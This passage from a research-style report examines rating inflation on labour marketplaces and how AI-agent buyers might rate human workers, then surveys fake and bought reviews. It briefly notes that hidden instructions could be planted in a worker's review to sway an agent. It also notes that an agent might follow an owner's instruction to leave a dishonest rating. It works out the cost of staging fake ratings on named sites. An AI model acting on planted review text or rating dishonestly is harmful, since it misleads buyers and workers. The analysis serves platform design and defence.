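Other employers avoid giving a bad public rating by leaving none. Those who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to do this, which also raises the average. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) identifies the same two motives among eBay buyers, fear of retaliation and discomfort at speaking badly of others. It also finds that a bad rating from one buyer makes some other buyers more likely to leave a rating, especially if their own experience was bad. If employers behave the same way, each criticism withheld makes the next one less likely.

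In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use employers' private scores to calculate a new figure for each worker's public profile. The figure changed only after five new scores had come in, so a worker could not tell which employer had given which score. The change helps separate fear from guilt as motives for generous scores, because it gave a new reason for generosity to employers who did not want to damage a worker's prospects, but not to those who only feared an angry worker.

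Private scores began to rise immediately, while the satisfaction expressed in written reviews hardly changed. Across 899,842 contracts, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the employer's words grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. This is small, about 8% of a standard deviation, but the gap kept widening by about 0.01 points a month. Filippas and colleagues projected in 2019 that at that pace the average score would reach the top of the scale about seven years after the change.

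They conclude that much of the reflected cost is guilt, because anonymity did not stop the rise. They also mention that workers may have started telling employers that the private score now mattered, in which case pressure also played a part. The study can't settle whether guilt or pressure mattered more, because it had no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private, only the written reviews as a stand-in.

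### The model and a worked example

Filippas and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how individually sensible choices can make ratings less useful for everyone. In the model, employers hire workers at random, see whether the job succeeded, and rate it good or bad. The next employer looks at the worker's latest rating and pays what the worker can be expected to produce.

An employer whose job went well always reports it. One whose job went badly gains something from honesty, since most people prefer telling the truth and some sites reward good reviewers. But an honest report lowers the worker's pay, and part of that loss comes back to the employer. A dissatisfied employer therefore hides the truth when

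b ≤ c × Δw

b is the benefit of honesty, Δw is the pay the worker loses through a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that falls back on the employer. The table lists every symbol with an example value. All amounts are fractions of what a successful job is worth.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of workers who are of the better kind | 0.5 |
| qH | Chance that a better worker succeeds at a job | 0.9 |
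| qL | Chance that a weaker worker succeeds at a job | 0.6 |
| k | Chance that a randomly chosen worker fails, θ(1−qH) + (1−θ)(1−qL) | 0.25 |
| b | Benefit an employer gets from honesty | 0.03 |
| c | Share of the worker's loss that comes back to the employer | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 across employers |
| F(x) | Share of employers whose c is at most x | x |
| p | Share of employers who report bad work honestly | To be found |

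Δw depends on what the next employer learns from each rating. Nobody in the model gives a bad rating after good work, so a bad rating always means a failed job. In the example, someone with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being one of the better workers (0.05 divided by 0.25) and earns 0.66.

A good rating can mean a success or a failure that the employer hid. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating has a 60% chance of being one of the better ones and earns 0.78, so a bad rating costs 0.12. If every dissatisfied employer lies, everyone gets a good rating. It then means nothing, the worker earns the average of 0.75, and a bad rating would cost 0.09. For any level of honesty in between, the formula is

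Δw(p) = θ(1−θ)(qH−qL)² / (k − pk²)

In the example, that is 0.0225 / (0.25 − 0.0625p).

The share of honest employers depends on the pay loss, which in turn depends on the share of honest employers. The market settles where the two agree:

p = F(b / Δw(p))

With the example's numbers this becomes p = 0.03 × (0.25 − 0.0625p) / 0.0225, which gives p ≈ 0.31, so only about 31% of dissatisfied employers report honestly. As a result, 92% of jobs get good feedback although only 75% went well. A worker with a good rating now has a 52.5% chance of being one of the better ones, barely above the 50% a buyer would assume with no rating.

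The model also describes how a market reaches this point. Suppose everyone starts out honest. In each round, a quarter of employers get bad work and decide whether honesty is worth the drawbacks. In the first round, three-quarters of that group decide it isn't, so the honest share falls from 100% to 81%. It then falls to 68% and 58%, in shrinking steps towards 31%. Ratings rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the real platform.

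The researchers describe a spiral in which bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, and fewer employers are willing to give one. In their basic model, however, a bad rating does less damage as more employers lie. A good rating then means less, so the pay loss from a bad one falls from 0.12 to about 0.098 in the example. The smaller loss slows the inflation and stops it before everyone lies.

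Filippas and colleagues make bad ratings do more damage over time in their model by adding a third outcome, a disaster, which only weaker workers cause and employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, a bad rating is more likely to mean a disaster. Suppose one in ten of the weaker workers' jobs is a disaster and the other numbers stay the same. When everyone is honest, a worker with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being one of the better workers. This falls to 14% when only 31% of employers report ordinary failures, and to zero when none do.

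Average ratings can rise in both versions, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell which one is closer to reality. A platform could find out by checking whether a two-star rating loses a worker more jobs today than it did ten years ago.

### When the rater is an AI agent

No published study has measured how AI agents rate the people they hire, partly because there has been little to measure. The listings that YeckehZaare studied don't show whether buyers accepted, paid for or rejected the work. Human Pages, where agents can rate workers, had no open listings when he checked again in August 2026.

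The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Execution Market, a site where AI agents post paid tasks for people. According to its documentation, agents and workers rate each other, and the ratings go on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. QuickNode's *Execution Market*, a page that displays these records, lists 22 labelled as ratings of workers. They average about 78 out of 100, which looks stricter than the ratings human employers give.

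These 22 ratings are weak evidence, though. They all came from one account, which the site owns and uses to submit transactions for its users, so it isn't clear how many agents were involved or whether a language model chose the numbers. They appear on the site's own record, not on any worker's. The page also lists 29 ratings, averaging about 94, of "executors", the site's word for whoever carries out a task. The jobs may have been tests.

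Much larger collections of ratings exist for AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined 155,300 ratings in registries that use ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. These scores also cluster near the top. Many on Ethereum are exactly 100, and most on BNB Chain are between 70 and 80. But 76 accounts wrote all 29,444 ratings on BNB Chain, and many of those ratings look like automated templates. According to *AgentValve* (2026), which cites the same study, more than 98% of the records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The high scores therefore don't show that machines are generous raters, because there may have been no job to rate.

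With so little data, the model is the best available guide to what AI buyers might do. The reflected cost c could be close to zero for an agent, because it doesn't have to face angry phone calls or avoid a neighbour. In this it resembles a reviewer of films or restaurants, and ratings on product and restaurant sites tend to be lower and more spread out than ratings between individuals. In the example, if no agent had a c above 0.25, every agent would report honestly and ratings would not inflate.

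The benefit of honesty, b, may be close to zero as well. A human reviewer may enjoy telling the truth or being known for it, while an agent gains nothing unless its instructions or training make honesty a goal. If b and c are both zero, neither answer is better under the model, and small influences determine which one the agent gives. Many of these push ratings up, such as the tendency of AI judges to accept unfinished work and the five-star sample review in RentAPerson's instructions.

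An agent's owner also has interests that can affect its ratings. An owner who needs the same courier every week wants the courier to stay friendly, so the reflected cost of a bad rating returns through the owner. But an owner who has found an excellent, cheap photographer could tell the agent to leave a mediocre rating or none, because the price may go up if other buyers notice the photographer. The model doesn't allow for this because it assumes that every bad rating is true. A human employer might be ashamed to write false criticism, but an agent might follow the instruction.

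Workers could in principle refuse to work for strict agents, and the agents' public profiles on Human Pages would help them do so. But applicants far outnumber jobs on RentAHuman, so a strict agent there would probably still find someone to hire.

It is hard to predict whether AI agents will raise ratings out of guilt. Private scores from 2015 suggest that human employers do so when they know a bad rating will hurt the worker, even if nobody can trace it to them. Language models may do something similar, because they learn from human writing and their developers usually train them to avoid harming people. Researchers could test this by giving agents identical proof of a mediocre job, then telling half of them that the rating is private and the other half that future employers will see it. If the second half gave higher ratings, that would suggest that AI agents also raise ratings to avoid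 hurting workers.

Even lenient agents may not produce the slow climb in ratings that human employers did. A model that keeps the same instructions should apply roughly the same standard over time, so ratings would jump when owners switch to a new model and stay level in between. Ratings could still climb gradually if agents read existing ratings before giving their own. An agent that sees an average of 4.9 could infer that four stars is harsh and rate more generously, just as human raters do.

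The pay loss Δw also depends on whether later buyers care about ratings. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* describes a 2026 experiment with simulated markets in which AI sellers know more than their AI customers about what the customers need. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers because the customers did not punish them. If AI buyers similarly ignore ratings when they hire people, a bad rating does not reduce the worker's pay, so raters have no reason to hide the truth, but their ratings don't help anyone.

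For some time, most sites will probably have both human and AI raters. The model can show what happens if half the raters are agents that always report honestly, the other half are people as in the example, and buyers can't tell which is which:

| | Everyone honest | People only | Half people, half honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied raters who report honestly | 100% | 31% | 64% |
| Jobs with a good rating | 75% | 92% | 84% |
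| Chance that a worker with a good rating is one of the better ones | 60% | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Pay lost through a bad rating | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.107 |

Honest agents make ratings more informative, but they also make human employers slightly less honest. A good rating means more than it did when only people rated, so a bad one hurts the worker more, and the share of dissatisfied human employers who report honestly drops from 31% to 28%.

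Mixing ratings from people and agents is also unfair to some workers. In this version of the example, people give good ratings to 93% of jobs and agents to 75%, for work of the same quality. A worker hired mostly by agents will look worse than an equally good worker hired mostly by people. A platform could correct for this only if it knew which raters were machines, which RentAHuman's labels did not reliably show.

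## Ways of asking for ratings that keep them informative

Employers on the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied knew more about their workers than their star ratings showed. A platform can therefore try to get better information by changing how and when it asks for ratings. Researchers have tested several such changes, but only on human raters, so whether a change would also improve AI buyers' ratings depends on why it worked on people.

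### Hiding each review until both sides have written

Until spring 2007, eBay published every rating as soon as a buyer or seller submitted it, so whoever rated second could return the other's praise or criticism. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) looked for this behavior in 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in 64%. When the seller rated second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second. A seller's negative rating came a median of 0.8 days after a negative one from the buyer, but 3 days after a positive one.

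Bolton and colleagues proposed that eBay change its rating system in one of two ways. With blind feedback, neither side would see the other's rating before giving its own. Alternatively, buyers would give extra ratings that sellers could not answer. Either change might leave complaints making up too much of the record, because some people rated satisfactory sales in the hope of getting a good rating in return. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of the others. eBay chose the one-sided ratings, and later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

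*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment with blind reviews that Airbnb ran in May and June 2014. In the control group, guests and hosts could read each other's reviews immediately, as everyone could before the experiment. In the other group, Airbnb showed neither review until both people had submitted a review or two weeks had passed since checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

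Retaliation fell, but the ratings barely changed. In *Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), guests in the blind group gave 31% fewer one-star ratings. The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. The average rating dropped by 0.25%, or roughly a hundredth of a star.

Guests wrote about 2% more reviews and hosts about 10% more, and both responded faster, so the shortage of reviews that Bolton and colleagues feared did not appear. INFORMS's *New Research Highlights Motivations of Reviewers* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, attributes this partly to curiosity, since writing a review was the quickest way to read the other party's. But Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, where poor sellers stay in a market because buyers can't tell them from good ones. Guests in the blind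 group did not book more trips afterwards either.

The evidence from eBay is more encouraging. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that eBay buyers became more satisfied once they no longer had to fear retaliation from sellers. Sellers did not leave in greater numbers, which suggests that the existing sellers behaved better. The results may differ from Airbnb's because the two sites had different amounts of retaliation to remove, though nobody has compared them directly.

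Blind reviews alone do not prevent rating inflation. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied already used them, and its ratings rose anyway, because hiding reviews does not stop raters from feeling guilty or receiving angry messages.

An AI buyer has even less reason to fear a worker's review, unless its owner cares about the agent's public profile. Hiding reviews until both sides have rated would still help on AI marketplaces. AI judges drift towards a score they have just seen, so an agent that first reads a worker's five-star review of it may give five stars in return. Someone could also hide instructions to the agent in the worker's review. And workers could criticise an agent without risking an automatic bad rating in return. Letting only buyers rate would be worse, because workers need a way to warn one another about agents that collect work and don't pay.

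### Replacing stars with descriptions

In summer 2018 the same labour market added an optional question to the form that clients fill in after a job. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed the results. The platform assigned each client at random to one of seven groups for 90 days. One group saw the old form with no extra question, and the others saw a question with six possible answers, worth 0 to 5 points. On the descriptive scales two answers were negative, one was neutral and three were positive, so clients could praise most workers and still single out the best. The four basic versions gave these results:

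| Question | Lowest and highest answers | Average (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| How the worker compared with expectations | "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| How the client rates the worker overall | "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| How the worker compares with others the client has hired | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
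| How the client rates the worker overall | 0 to 5 | 4.59 |

Clients gave a five in 80.6% of ratings on the numerical scale, but chose the top answer at most 35.8% of the time on the descriptive scales. Two of the versions asked the same question with different answer choices, and that difference alone lowered the average from 4.59 to 3.65.

The remaining two groups saw variations of the comparison with other workers. Telling clients that their answer would not affect the worker's score barely changed the average (3.78 against 3.76). Shuffling the order of the answers lowered it to 3.46, because clients tended to pick whichever answer came first.

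Garg and Johari think that verbal descriptions keep ratings informative because they make generous ratings feel dishonest. A client who gives a mediocre worker five stars is only doing what everyone else does, but calling that worker the best they have ever hired would be plainly false.

A lower average doesn't prove that ratings are more informative, since clients might have chosen middle answers at random. Garg and Johari had no independent record of quality, so they looked at whether clients rehired the workers they had rated. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired the worker at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numerical five. Clients who gave a numerical four or less almost never rehired, so the numerical scale mostly separated acceptable workers from unacceptable ones. On the descriptive scales, the chance of rehiring fell more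 gradually with each lower answer.

Some workers had clients in several groups. If a worker had at least three ratings from the other groups, they averaged those ratings to estimate the worker's quality. Most workers scored high on the numerical scale whatever their estimated quality, and the comparison scale separated them better. An estimate from about three ratings is noisy, though, and the ratings came from scales with different meanings.

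Finally, Garg and Johari calculated how quickly each scale would let a platform rank its workers correctly. Suppose that every worker has k ratings and the platform ranks workers by average score. Let W be the share of pairs of workers that the platform puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking gives W = 1. As ratings accumulate, the shortfall shrinks roughly as

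1 − W ≈ e^(−rk)

A scale with a larger r needs fewer ratings. To see how inflation lowers r, take a simplified case in which the platform records only whether a worker received the top answer. If excellent workers receive it with probability p and adequate workers with probability q, Garg and Johari's general formula becomes

r = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)))

On an inflated scale, p might be 0.95 and q 0.85, which gives r ≈ 0.030. On a descriptive scale with p = 0.50 and q = 0.20, r ≈ 0.105. The platform would need about 3.5 times as many ratings on the inflated scale to tell excellent workers from adequate ones as reliably as on the descriptive scale. With the real data, every descriptive scale had a higher r than the numerical one. Changing the number of points assigned to each answer helped much less than changing the words.

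The descriptive scales may lose their advantage over time. Their average ratings did not rise during the 90 days, whereas ratings on a new numerical scale rose by about 0.3 stars in its first three months on the same platform in 2007. But clients who gave many ratings became more generous on some of the descriptive scales, at a rate that would add 0.8 to 1.4 points after 100 ratings. The answers were also private and did not affect search results. They might start to climb once they affect workers' prospects, as the private scores did in 2015.

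Marketplaces give AI buyers little guidance on what each star means, and a shared set of descriptions could bring different models' standards closer together. But if a description asks whether a courier is the best the agent has hired, an agent that keeps no memory of earlier jobs can't tell, and a language model may answer anyway. A scale from "Terrible" to "Best possible" avoids this problem because it doesn't ask for a comparison with past hires.

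Descriptive rating scales suit some jobs better than others. Garg and Johari warn that on platforms for standard services, such as rides and deliveries, asking customers to compare workers with the average may put needless pressure on workers, when the platform mainly needs to find the bad ones. Couriers have little room to deliver a parcel exceptionally well, so an AI marketplace could keep the descriptive scale for photography, translation and design.

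### Making the rating decide who comes back

Reflected cost discourages employers from rating honestly. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019), a system first presented in 2016, is meant to discourage overly generous ratings too. It uses a buyer's ratings to decide who sees that buyer's next task first. Workers with the top rating get immediate access. When they begin to lose interest, the system opens the task to workers with a middle rating, and last to those with the lowest. A buyer who overrates a careless worker is therefore likely to get the same worker back. Workers rate buyers in the same way, and Boomerang puts tasks from the buyers they rated highly at the top of their task list.

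Gaikwad and colleagues tested this on 35 people who had posted small online tasks before. Each person reviewed seven workers' results on each of three tasks, such as summarising a video. In the control group, the ratings had no consequences. In the Boomerang group, a top rating doubled a worker's chance of returning for the next task and the lowest rating halved it. Everyone then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times, and the researchers counted how many of those choices the earlier ratings predicted.

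The control group's ratings predicted 3.9 choices out of 10, hardly more than the 3.3 expected from guessing, while the Boomerang group's ratings predicted 4.6. Top ratings dropped from 15.2 to 8.7 out of 21, so the incentive removed much of the inflation but added only a modest amount of information. In a matching test with 42 workers who rated buyers, the score rose from 4.5 to 5.6.

Some of the improvement in the Boomerang experiment could come from clearer wording rather than from the consequences attached to ratings, a possibility that Garg and Johari's results make more important. The control group chose between "I like this", "Default" and "I don't like this", while the Boomerang group also saw what each answer would do, such as giving the worker early access to future tasks. The researchers also simulated the effect on later tasks, using results that workers had submitted beforehand,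 so nobody risked real money.

An AI buyer that hires often has this incentive only if it chooses workers by its own old ratings, since overrating a poor courier would then mislead it later. RentAPerson and Human Pages show agents a worker's overall rating, on which one buyer's stars may have little effect. An agent could keep private notes on the couriers it has used, but nothing connects those notes to the public rating, so it could write "do not rehire" in them and still leave five stars on the site.

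A marketplace could make an agent's ratings affect its own later hires by using them to order its search results. A language model doesn't suffer from a second bad delivery the way a human customer does, so the effect would have to come through its instructions, which could truthfully state that a top rating will make this courier the first one offered to the same owner next time. The agent would then have to judge whether the owner should get this courier again, which is a more concrete question than how many stars to give. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving two groups of agents the same proof of work and telling only one group about the consequence.

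Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plans to post only one task has little reason to rate carefully. Many errands are one-time tasks, since an owner may need a parcel collected in a distant city only once.

### Counting the buyers who leave no rating

Dissatisfied customers often leave no rating, so a platform can learn from missing ratings. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a measure for eBay called effective percent positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, instead of only the rated ones as the usual percentage does.

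Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first has 60 positive ratings, one negative rating and 39 buyers who left no rating. The second has 80 positive ratings, two negative ratings and 18 buyers who left none. The usual percentage, which is the positive share of ratings, puts the first seller slightly ahead, at 98.4% against 97.6%. Effective percent positive, which is the share of all sales that received a positive rating, puts the second far ahead, at 80% against 60%.

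eBay's conventional score barely distinguished between sellers. More than 90% of the sellers whom Nosko and Tadelis studied had ratings that were at least 98% positive, according to Garg and Johari, and disputes were more common than negative ratings. Nosko and Tadelis therefore ran an experiment that changed the search ranking for one group of buyers so that sellers with a high effective percent positive appeared more often. Those buyers were significantly more likely than the control group to buy on eBay again, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The experiment went further than most by showing that buyers benefited from better information even though they never saw the new measure. eBay put the measure directly into its ranking, whereas Airbnb's blind reviews left guests to notice small differences in stars and text.

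This measure would mislead on a marketplace with many AI buyers if it counted every missing review equally. An agent may leave no review only because its software has no command for posting one or, on RentAPerson, because it skipped the booking step. Couriers who worked for such agents would look worse through no fault of their own.

A fairer version would compare each missing review with the buyer's reviewing habits. If an agent reviews nine jobs out of ten and skips this one, the omission may be informative. If it has never reviewed anyone, the platform should leave the job out of the calculation. Human Pages would gain more from counting the jobs that buyers refused to approve, but it would still need to find out who was responsible, because a buyer can also abandon a job after the worker has done it.

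### Paying for reviews

The simplest way to get missing reviews is to pay real customers to write them. Airbnb tried this between 2014 and 2016 on listings that had no reviews. It emailed guests who still had not written a review about eight or nine days after checkout. Half were offered a $25 coupon for writing one, and the other half only got a reminder.

An early version of the resulting paper, *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), sets out why this might work. More reviews should help buyers learn about a seller sooner, and paid reviews may cover qualities that volunteers leave out. The coupon did bring in reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, report that it raised the review rate by 53%, and that the extra reviews were more negative on average. (Their summary of 2020 had put the increase at 70%.)

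An extra review raised a listing's bookings by 9.1% over the following 120 days, but those bookings were for fewer nights, and the researchers found no reliable change in revenue. The coupon did not lead to better stays either. In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, Fradkin explains that the paid reviews were less closely related to listing quality than the unpaid ones, although their lower scores made them look more honest. Fradkin and Holtz point out that Airbnb's design also limited the effect of a single review, because the site rounded the stars and showed them only after a listing had three ratings.

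The result suggests that a lower average rating doesn't necessarily mean a remedy has made ratings more informative. People who write reviews only for a coupon may give low ratings without much thought, and a careless three-star rating is no more useful to the next buyer than a careless five-star one.

A marketplace can make AI buyers rate every job without offering them coupons, either by adding a line to their instructions or by refusing to open a new task until they have rated the last one. The danger, as on Airbnb, is that the extra ratings would be poor. For example, an agent that received one blurred photograph would still have to choose a number. Sites that require a rating should therefore let the agent answer that it can't tell, and should leave such answers out of the average.

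### Leaving out what the worker could not control

Toxtli and colleagues built Reputation Agent to catch reviews that blame workers unfairly. It checks a review once the customer has finished typing. If the text faults the worker for something that the site's own policies treat as outside the worker's control, the tool shows a polite note beside the text box that explains the problem and suggests a rewrite. The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 real reviews for each of three markets, modelled on Uber, Grubhub and Upwork.

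They then asked 480 people who had been customers on the relevant market to review a worker after an imagined bad experience. In the Uber story, the driver was polite and followed the recommended route, but heavy traffic made the passenger miss a meeting and lose a contract. The tool raised the share of reviews that were fair to the driver from 10% to as much as 70%. Across the three markets, people corrected 67.1% of the reviews that were unfair at first. The correction rate was highest for the food delivery, at up to 81%, and lowest for a translation that a software fault had cut short, at 53% to 58%.

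Of the 46 people who refused to change their reviews, 36% wanted time to calm down and think about the circumstances, and 21% felt that a change would be a lie. A quarter thought the worker should have done more, for example that a driver should know the city better than the navigation software. "Fair" in this study means consistent with the platform's policies, which a customer can reasonably disagree with.

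A rating form can weaken the effect of the prompt. Uber's form listed "poor route" as a complaint, although Uber's policy tells drivers to follow the recommended route. Several participants chose that complaint and then blamed the driver for the traffic. Adding star questions lowered the number of fair reviews on the Uber and Upwork forms, but not on Grubhub's, which separates the courier's performance from the platform's. The study didn't test whether people also gave fairer star ratings, and no participant had really lost a contract.

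A marketplace could give an AI buyer the same guidance before it writes anything, and an agent is unlikely to refuse out of anger. But a detector that relies on the agent's comment would miss any cause the agent never discovered. To find those causes, the marketplace would have to make the agent ask the worker for an explanation before giving a low rating. One participant in the human study similarly asked for a chance for buyer and worker to talk before the review.

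### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Evidence from human raters | Size of the effect | Would it carry over to AI raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide reviews until both sides have written | Airbnb experiment (Fradkin and colleagues) | Five-star share from 74% to 73%; no measurable gain for the market | Partly. Agents have little fear of revenge, but they could no longer copy the worker's score |
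| Let only buyers rate | eBay's reforms (Klein and colleagues) | More satisfied buyers; no increase in sellers leaving | Poorly. It removes a fear that agents hardly have and silences workers |
| Replace stars with descriptions | Labour-market experiment (Garg and Johari) | Top answers from 80.6% to 35.8% or less; better prediction of rehiring | Probably, for skilled work, if the wording doesn't require memory of past hires |
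| Let ratings decide who returns | Small experiment with simulated consequences (Gaikwad and colleagues) | Predicted choices from 3.9 to 4.6 out of 10 | Only for repeat buyers, and only if the site links an agent's ratings to its later search results |
| Count silent buyers | eBay search experiment (Chicago Booth) | Buyers significantly more likely to return | Only after adjusting for agents that never leave reviews |
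| Pay for reviews | Airbnb experiment (Fradkin and Holtz) | 53% more reviews; no reliable change in revenue | Payment is unnecessary, since a site can require ratings, but careless ones would still add noise |
| Prompt raters about unfair blame | Imagined scenarios (Toxtli and colleagues) | 67.1% of unfair reviews corrected | Probably, if the agent can find out what caused the problem |

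## Fake, bought and coerced ratings, and the defences against them

The remedies that researchers tried on eBay, Airbnb and freelance sites were designed for real buyers who received real work and had to decide how honestly to rate it. But some ratings describe jobs that never happened, some come from customers paid to give five stars, and some reflect a quarrel over pay more than the quality of the work.

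### Who gains from a false rating

Workers have the clearest motive to manipulate ratings, because better ratings bring more jobs. A worker can pay real customers for good reviews, or open buyer accounts, stage jobs that nobody does and leave five stars for each. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts, many accounts that one operator uses to pose as many independent people or agents. A worker who wants a good record quickly can rent an established account from its owner. The ratings on that account may all be genuine, but they describe another person's work.

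Rivals gain by planting bad ratings on a competitor, and buyers gain by threatening workers with bad ratings, for example to get an extra errand for free or to keep the work without paying. New workers are the easiest targets because they have few ratings. A single one-star rating lowers a courier's average from 5 to 4.33 if they have five earlier ratings, but only to 4.96 if they have 100. An AI buyer could send the same threat to hundreds of couriers in a minute, although no study has yet counted such threats.

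Evidence of rating fraud on freelance sites is limited. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, including opening accounts in bulk and manipulating social media. Freelancers therefore do sell services that could be used to fake ratings, but the 30% figure doesn't measure how many of the site's own ratings are false.

### The trade in fake Amazon reviews

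Much more is known about fake reviews in online shops. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 groups on a typical day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, though some people belonged to several groups.

The seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested member replies privately. The seller tells the member what to search for instead of sending a link, which might alert Amazon's software. The member buys the product, waits about ten days and writes a detailed five-star review, often with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

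Amazon labels such a review "Verified Purchase", which is accurate because the sale took place. Requiring ratings to come from paying customers therefore didn't stop this trade, and it made the fakes more convincing.

He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews. New reviews per week roughly doubled after a seller bought reviews. Average ratings rose and then fell back within two to four weeks, while sales stayed higher for longer. To test whether the fakes caused the extra sales, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews at once. Sellers who had bought reviews just before it got little benefit from them but otherwise behaved like other review buyers, so they could serve as a comparison group. The comparison showed that the fakes increased sales.

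Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on these products, and it seems to have picked the right ones. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already made their sales.

He et al. found that after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products, and the complaints focused on quality. This is evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews could be harmless because sellers of good new products, who have the most to gain from being discovered, might buy most of them, much as they buy advertising. Part of the rise may come from customers whose hopes were too high, since a mediocre product disappoints more when it has 4.8 stars, but the fake reviews had misled those customers too.

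These findings concern products and human shoppers. A courier may have ten ratings where a phone charger has thousands, so a few bought ratings would change a courier's average far more.

### What twenty fake ratings cost

The number of fakes a worker needs follows from the arithmetic of averages. If a worker has n ratings with an average of m and wants an average of T, the number of invented five-star ratings is

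k = n × (T − m) / (5 − T)

rounded up. A worker with five ratings averaging 4.0 who wants 4.8 needs 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20.

RentAPerson allows ten agent registrations an hour from one internet address, according to *OpenClaw Agent Skill*, so registering twenty buyer accounts takes at most two hours. Each account needs a booking before it can leave a review, and making a booking takes a single command. RentAPerson's instructions don't mention any check that the buyer paid. If the site makes no such check, someone could post fake reviews without spending any money.

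If the site does require payment, the worker pays themselves through the fake buyers and loses only the site's commission. Assuming jobs of $5 and a fee of 10%, twenty fakes cost $10. The price rises with the length of the record:

| Honest ratings, averaging 4.0 | Fakes needed to reach 4.8 | Commission lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | $10 |
| 50 | 200 | $100 |
| 500 | 2,000 | $1,000 |

A worker with 500 mediocre ratings can more cheaply abandon the account and open a new one, where twenty staged jobs produce a perfect 5.0 rating for $10.

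Damaging a rival takes fewer ratings than building a reputation, because one star is further from a typical average than five stars are. After the twenty fakes, the worker in the example has 25 ratings averaging 4.8, and seven one-star ratings would bring that average below 4.0. On a site that requires a job behind each rating, the attacker would have to hire the victim seven times. RentAPerson lets an agent book a named person directly, and its instructions don't describe that person having to accept. If acceptance isn't required, a rival could review jobs the victim never agreed to.

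### Fake feedback about AI agents

Fake ratings are even cheaper in the blockchain registries of AI agents that follow the ERC-8004 standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* puts the median cost of posting one rating at 5.5 cents on the Ethereum blockchain, 0.4 cents on BNB Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. A single top rating can lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The agents on Base had received a median of $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

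The standard also sets no limits on the numbers a rater can enter, whereas a star scale has a fixed range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

An agent's owner can't rate it, but can fund a new account and rate the agent from there. The researchers therefore traced which account had first funded each reviewer. By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to groups that may have been coordinated. Without those reviewers' ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on the three blockchains, respectively, would have no ratings.

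A shared source of money is only a reason for suspicion, since a company may fund several agents for honest reasons. Self-praise alone also doesn't explain the scores. Among agents that still had ratings after the suspect ones were removed, the suspect ratings had raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Chain. The researchers found large groups of accounts that worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated filler than campaigns for particular agents.

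These ratings are of AI agents that sell services, and the registries require no job or payment before someone leaves one. Marketplaces for human workers usually require at least a booking, so these percentages probably overstate the problem there. They still show what happens when ratings are nearly free and nobody checks them.

### Making each fake cost something

A marketplace can refuse to count a rating unless it can confirm that a buyer paid for the job and the worker delivered it. Requiring a verified transaction means that a fake rating costs a commission instead of being free. How well this works depends on who confirms the payment. On Human Pages, software checks cryptocurrency payments against the blockchain, but a payment by PayPal or bank transfer counts once the worker confirms receiving it. That protects an honest worker from a buyer who lies about paying, but it doesn't stop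 one person from acting as both buyer and worker and confirming a payment that never happened.

Human Pages also limits each agent to 15 job offers a day, which would slow down anyone staging fake offers. But an agent can bypass the limit by paying $0.25 per offer, so twenty staged offers would cost at most $5.

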